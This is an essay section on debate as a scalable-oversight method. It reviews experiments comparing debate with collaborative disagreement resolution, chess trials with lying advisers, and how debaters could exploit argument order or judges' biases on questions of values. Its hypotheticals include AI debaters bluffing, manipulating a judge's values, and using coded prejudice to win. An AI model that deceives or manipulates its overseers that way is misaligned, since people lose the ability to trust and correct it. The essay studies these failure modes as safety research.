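*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on much harder questions and found that it did badly. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three tests of expert knowledge. Each question went to a pair of strong language models, either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept 620 questions that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models,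 GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the alternative, the models tried to find the truth together. On every turn, each model identified the main point of disagreement (the crux) and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and then the judge gave an answer.

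| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better, and on Humanity's Last Exam it scored only 33% to 44%, perhaps because the wrong answers to those questions were easier to make convincing.

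Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and test, but the judge contributed almost nothing to this result. The two models agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer. A supervisor who trusted the stronger model would have done slightly better.

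The discussions did help, though. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset of questions where each model was right about half the time, so always trusting one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% on these questions, and debate averaged 42%.

The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge much in spotting the failures. The researchers counted "high" confidence as a 75% chance of being right and measured the squared error. A model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it nearly always said "high", even when it was wrong.

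Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof assumes that a judge who can't answer questions alone can't tell which of two arguments is better either. The case for debate depends on that assumption being false. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge that could solve only one logic puzzle in eight became much better at recognising wrong solutions when it heard a critic. A judge could check those solutions against the puzzle, but a weak model may have no way to check a claim about graduate-level chemistry.

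Jiang and colleagues also found that the results depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest of three judges, but debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games and found that all four worked less well as the supervised system got stronger, though debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability.

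The main weakness of disagreement resolution is that it relies on the models trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models do, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to models that don't. They didn't train the models on the outcome. If training rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, a judge who couldn't understand their reasons would reward them for agreeing on almost anything. Debate at least gives one side a reason to object, although an objection helps little if the judge can't assess it.

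### Chess players with dishonest advisers

In chess, experts can mislead a novice, and a computer can check afterwards who was right. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reports a game organised on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety. A player rated roughly 800 to 900 faced a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Zane and two other advisers, all rated roughly 1500 to 1600, suggested moves to the player. Zane advised honestly, while the other two wanted the player to lose.

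The player won but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given good advice early on to build trust, and the program collapsed before he could exploit that trust. He invented a danger to talk the player out of a queen move that Zane supported. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. Near the end, Zane recommended a sacrifice that he thought led to an easy win, but the player refused because it looked like a trick.

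The second and last game went worse. A near-beginner took advice from players rated about 1900. Short of time, he followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. He lost his queen on the next move. The advisers had found it hard to discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to show why he was right.

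Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, ran a similar trial in writing and played both the honest and the deceptive adviser. One reader at first agreed with the honest adviser's move, but he couldn't check the supporting analysis beyond about three moves, grew suspicious and chose the deceptive adviser's move instead. Two stronger players also preferred the worse move. Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength and that he had explained the better one badly.

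In a second position, readers could question both advisers, and the same reader became 75% confident in the liar. The liar's move turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. The reader never asked about the reply that refuted it, and the advisers could only answer questions, so the honest adviser had no chance to mention that reply. Even after seeing the computer's analysis, the reader couldn't understand why the move was bad.

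Willis saw a dilemma in this, because the right move depended on long, concrete lines of play that readers couldn't follow, while both sides could argue equally well from general principles. In debate's original form, the two advisers can settle a chess question by playing the position against each other until one of them wins, but none of these trials allowed that. For a programmer's hunch about code, there is no comparable game to play out.

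### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues didn't expect debate to answer every question. They would let a debater claim that a question is too hard to settle, but would tell the judge to reward that claim only if the debater can defend it. Otherwise, a debater could make the same claim about every question.

Suppose the question is who wins a board game from a given position, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game would go on too long to tell. The two then play, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice was right. Alice can't prove her claim just by showing that some ways of playing go on for thousands of moves, because Bob may be able to force a quick win.

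The same rule could help with the diamond. A debater who knows the diamond is gone but can't prove it could argue that the video is inconclusive. That would understate what the debater knows, but it might be enough for people to reject the plan.

It is difficult to get debaters to plead ignorance at the right rate. If they do so too often for debate to be useful, the designers will notice. The designers may not notice if debaters do so too rarely, because an unjustified answer wins whenever the opponent can't convince the judge that it is unjustified.

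Counting how often debaters plead ignorance doesn't show whether they do it on the right questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, debaters could defend the truth on 60 and should plead ignorance on the other 40. If they plead ignorance 40 times, they may have chosen the right 40, or they may have given up on 40 questions they could have answered and bluffed on the 40 they couldn't. To tell these cases apart, the designers would have to know which questions have an argument the judge could follow, and on the hardest questions only the debaters might know that.

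## Debates about values

Suppose a minister has $10 million left in an emergency fund. It could pay to rescue a miner who will otherwise die underground, or to build road barriers that would prevent five deaths over the next few years. Two debaters accept these facts but still disagree about what the minister should do.

Most disagreements about values are partly about facts, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that the two can't be cleanly separated. If one debater showed that the barriers wouldn't prevent any deaths, the disagreement about them would disappear. Debate can help with the factual part as it does with any factual question. How much it can help with the rest depends on whether there is any fact about what the minister ought to do beyond the minister's own considered answer.

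### What could make an answer right

According to ideal-observer theories, the right answer to a question about values is the one a person would give if they were fully informed, impartial and thinking clearly. John Rawls described how people might work towards such an answer by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. If values are whatever this process produces, and it always produces the same result, then that result is correct by definition and debate only has to reveal it.

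That still requires instructions *M* that describe the right kind of reflection. Nobody has written down what it means to finish reflecting on a value, whereas it is clear when someone has finished checking 10,000 photographs for wolves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses reflective equilibrium as its standard but says the concept may not be well defined for real people. It cites the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that each of us has a perfectly rational self hidden under our psychological errors.

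Other philosophers think that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone would endorse. On this view, a judge who gives foreigners' lives less weight could be wrong even if no amount of reflection would change their mind. Such a judge would lead a debate to a wrong answer, just as the judge who mistakes a sheepdog for a wolf does. The moral mistake is harder to find because a zoologist can identify a sheepdog, but there is no moral expert whose verdicts everyone accepts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes no position on whether objective moral truth exists, and says only that nobody can yet use it as a target for training, so designers have to work with what people consider good.

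A person might also reach different conclusions on reflection, depending on which arguments they hear first. Debate would then have no single considered answer to reveal, and the debaters could choose which conclusion the judge reaches.

### The same arguments in two orders

The minister could hear two arguments. One is that five deaths are worse than one, and the road victims' families will grieve just as much as the miner's. The other is that the miner is alive, we can reach him, and decent people don't leave someone to die to save money for something else.

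This minister adopts a principle when an argument for it is convincing. If a later argument conflicts with the principle, the minister tries to explain the conflict before considering giving up the principle.

| | Numbers first | Rescue first |
|---|---|---|
| Principle adopted | Save as many lives as possible | Never abandon someone you can reach |
| Response to the other argument | The miner seems more important only because we know his name | Numbers matter when choosing between safety programmes, but not when someone is waiting for help |
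| Final view | Build the barriers | Rescue the miner |

Both final views are consistent, and neither rests on a factual error. Each includes an explanation of why the opposing argument seemed convincing, so hearing that argument again doesn't change either view. The minister may be too attached to the first principle, but Rawls's method also lets people keep a principle and give up a judgment that conflicts with it.

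In a debate before this judge, whoever speaks first wins with either answer, so the reward gives the first speaker no reason to prefer either one. A first speaker with some other motive for wanting the barriers could therefore get them without losing any reward.

Irving and colleagues said that debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end, and they suggested checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. That check would miss the problem here, because this minister's opinion settles after the first statement and never moves. To find the problem, the designers would have to run the debate in the opposite order with a similar judge who hadn't heard it before. If the judge were a language model, they could reset it and use it again.

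The order of arguments is also a problem for the proofs, which assume that the human-judgment oracle *O* answers a given question the same way, or with the same probability, whatever came before. If the minister's answer depends on what came earlier, *M* has to specify an order, and whoever writes *M* determines *M*^*O*(*x*) by choosing that order. *M* could instead present the arguments in both orders and give an answer only if the results agree. The minister's results would differ, so the honest answer would be that reflection doesn't settle the question, and a debater could defend that answer by pointing to the two orders. With ten arguments, however, there are more than 3.6 million orders, and a debater can search for one that produces the answer it wants.

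Roger Dearnaley raised a similar problem in a comment on Irving's proposal for dealing with systematic errors. Dearnaley would have AI systems study human values, including the mistakes people make when they report them, and use the results to build better-aligned successors. He asked whether this process would have one stable end point or several, and how people would choose between them. He thought debate might be essential for that choice, but the outcome of such a debate could itself depend on the order of the arguments.

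Language models already show effects of this kind. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When pairs of models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on at most 3.1% of posts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs on 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was among those that conformed most to earlier verdicts, and its answers depended strongly on speaking order. The models were looking for the correct verdict together, with no judge and no reward for winning, so the experiment shows how unstable moral verdicts can be but not how trained debaters would use that instability.

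### Arguing people out of a moral mistake

Irving and colleagues recognised that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that are wrong to begin with. They proposed a test that measures how a bias changes as debates get longer. They thought it might suit questions about fairness, and that researchers needn't wait for AI systems that could debate freely before trying it.

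*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes one way to test debate on a question of values. It builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, under white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. In the debate version, a judge would hear arguments for and against calling an applicant back, then decide. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore measure the gap in call-back rates between the two groups of names and see whether longer debates reduce it.

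A smaller gap would be good evidence that debate helps people apply a principle they already hold, but weaker evidence about its effect on people whose principles are wrong. A judge who openly favours discrimination isn't being inconsistent, so an honest debater has no contradiction to expose. Judges would also know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers who received the original résumés.

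Debate could also make such a bias worse. A debater might appeal to the judge's prejudice without mentioning the applicant's name, by saying that the applicant wouldn't fit in. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that AI systems could learn to use coded racial language because it persuades people. It predicts that debate would amplify judges' existing tendencies, so judges would become less biased if they correct a bias once someone points it out, and more biased if they welcome arguments for it.

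There is little evidence on which of these would happen. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate, which they could measure only because they knew the answers. Their 2025 study of moral and other contested questions used a language model as the judge and had no answer key, so they defined lying as arguing for something the debater doesn't believe. This lets researchers test whether sincere debaters win, which matters because the models tended to pick the side they expected the judge to favour. It doesn't test whether the debaters' values are good, since a debater can sincerely hold terrible ones.

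The 2025 study also shows how hard it can be to tell what a model believes about such questions. The researchers discarded 155 of their 300 initial questions because at least one of the four models changed its answer when they reworded the question. If a human judge's answers were as sensitive to wording, the debaters could influence the verdict through their phrasing of the question.

### Is moral philosophy a separate problem?

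The safety case sketch from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leaves out value judgments but still assumes that people give good answers to the questions that reach them. Wei Dai challenged this assumption in a 2025 discussion of the sketch.

Dai worried that debates, during training or later, might present judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. A judge could give a confused answer or reason about the question philosophically, which Dai regards as people's general method for dealing with unfamiliar questions. But philosophy is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn. People also accept bad philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai saw the split between analytic and continental philosophy as a sign that philosophers' conclusions depend on their starting points. He hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but doubted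 that the process would survive much pressure from systems optimised to influence it.

Irving broadly shared these concerns. He suggested replacing some human judgments with formal specifications, which people could check using questions they already answer well. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory of a philosophical subject is correct. His examples of theories that had looked good until people examined them more closely were decision theory, which is about how a rational agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from evidence.

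Irving thought both theories had lasted well, as Newton's physics has, which is wrong at very high speeds but still used by engineers every day. If AI systems discovered a better theory that people couldn't check, a debater could still win by arguing that a question lies outside the range where the old theory is reliable, which should be easier than explaining the new one. People would lose the answers to some questions but could trust the rest. Irving said this would be enough only if people could manage without the better theory, and they might not be able to if they faced competing AI systems that used it.

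Dai's strongest reply was that people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where those theories are right. Physicists know the speeds and distances at which they have tested Newton's theory, but there is no comparable record for moral principles. The minister would have been equally confident in either principle.

Another participant defended UK AISI's approach by distinguishing questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no answer until people decide what they want. The first kind is a problem for debate, but the problem will probably appear sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy. Ethical questions, on this view, are of the second kind. Deliberating about them in the wrong way could waste most of the value of the future, but that is a separate problem from making debate work.

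The case for keeping the problems separate is strong if people choose the method of deliberation, *M*, first. A debate then succeeds if it reliably reports *M*^*O*(*x*), even if *M* is a poor method. People could use debate for technical research now and take as long as they need to choose an *M* for ethics.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that defending people against manipulation by AI may require understanding how philosophy works (metaphilosophy), and that this may take at least several decades. He doubts that people will have that long. In another comment, Dai writes that people still lack an account of how to reflect on values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. He thinks this is difficult partly because people also use moral positions to compete for status and don't like to admit it.

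The two problems are not separate when the debate itself is the deliberation. Nobody gave the minister an *M*, so the order the debaters chose decided the matter. The argument for separation is therefore a good reason to keep value questions out of debates, as the safety case sketch does, but it doesn't justify trusting debates about them. Keeping them out completely may be difficult, because even a debate about whether an AI system is safe enough to release involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

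### Present intentions and better values

Suppose the minister has already decided to rescue the miner and asks only for the best plan. The answer doesn't depend on the debate, because some plans do what the minister wants and others don't. If one plan would flood a neighbouring village's wells, the opponent can point this out, and the minister will recognise it as something to avoid. The minister may also realise that a verdict was bad after seeing the result.

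A system that serves the minister's present intentions would carry out the rescue even if the minister ought to have chosen the barriers. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that AI should be aligned to human preferences at all, noting that some people are sadists. A system could instead serve the values a person ought to hold, but training it would require some signal of what those values are.

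The answer that wins a debate is the one the judge approves of after hearing the arguments. For a request like the rescue plan, the verdict is close to the judge's present intentions. For a question about what ought to be done, it includes only the moral improvements that debaters can persuade the judge to accept. A debater who defends a moral truth that the judge finds absurd will lose. Eighteenth-century landowners, for example, would probably have found the case for giving women the vote weird. An interview from the research organisation Forethought discusses the danger that people who reject moral conclusions because they seem weird could lock in mediocre values.

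The same reward also gives debaters a reason to change what the judge wants. A debater who can't find a good rescue plan might win by persuading the minister to give up on the rescue. The designers could ask judges what they want before the debate and again a week after it, when a change made only under pressure might have worn off. But indoctrination can last as long as moral insight, so a lasting change doesn't show that the judge's values have improved.

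### When judges disagree

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mostly considers the values of a single person, because even that problem is hard. Its authors expect people and cultures to still disagree about some values at reflective equilibrium.

Debate could hide such a disagreement. Suppose that 60% of judges favour the rescue and 40% favour the barriers, whatever order they hear the arguments in. A debater who says "rescue" beats one who says "barriers" in 60% of debates, so both debaters learn to say "rescue" every time, and the trained system's answer doesn't show that 40% of judges disagree. A larger jury doesn't help, because it makes a majority for the rescue more certain. On factual questions, a majority vote can cancel out judges' mistakes, but if there is no fact beyond what each judge would endorse, the 40% haven't made a mistake.

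Selecting better judges is also harder when debates are about values. Designers can test candidates on factual questions with known answers, but a test of moral judgment would favour people who agree with whoever wrote it. They could instead select people who evaluate factual arguments well and hope that the skill carries over, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists as an open question whether judging ability transfers between subjects.

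Sometimes the question determines who should judge. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Players in one community may agree that returning at least half is right, while players elsewhere have a different rule. Finding out what a player in a given community should do requires asking people from that community.

When disagreements remain, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that AI systems recognise them and either choose an action that is reasonable on every side's view or wait while people deliberate further. A debater could learn to recommend this if judges rewarded it for describing a disagreement accurately. The paper expresses hope that waiting is usually safe but notes that it isn't always, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must steer left or right around an obstacle. The minister has the same problem, because the miner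 will die if the deliberation takes too long.
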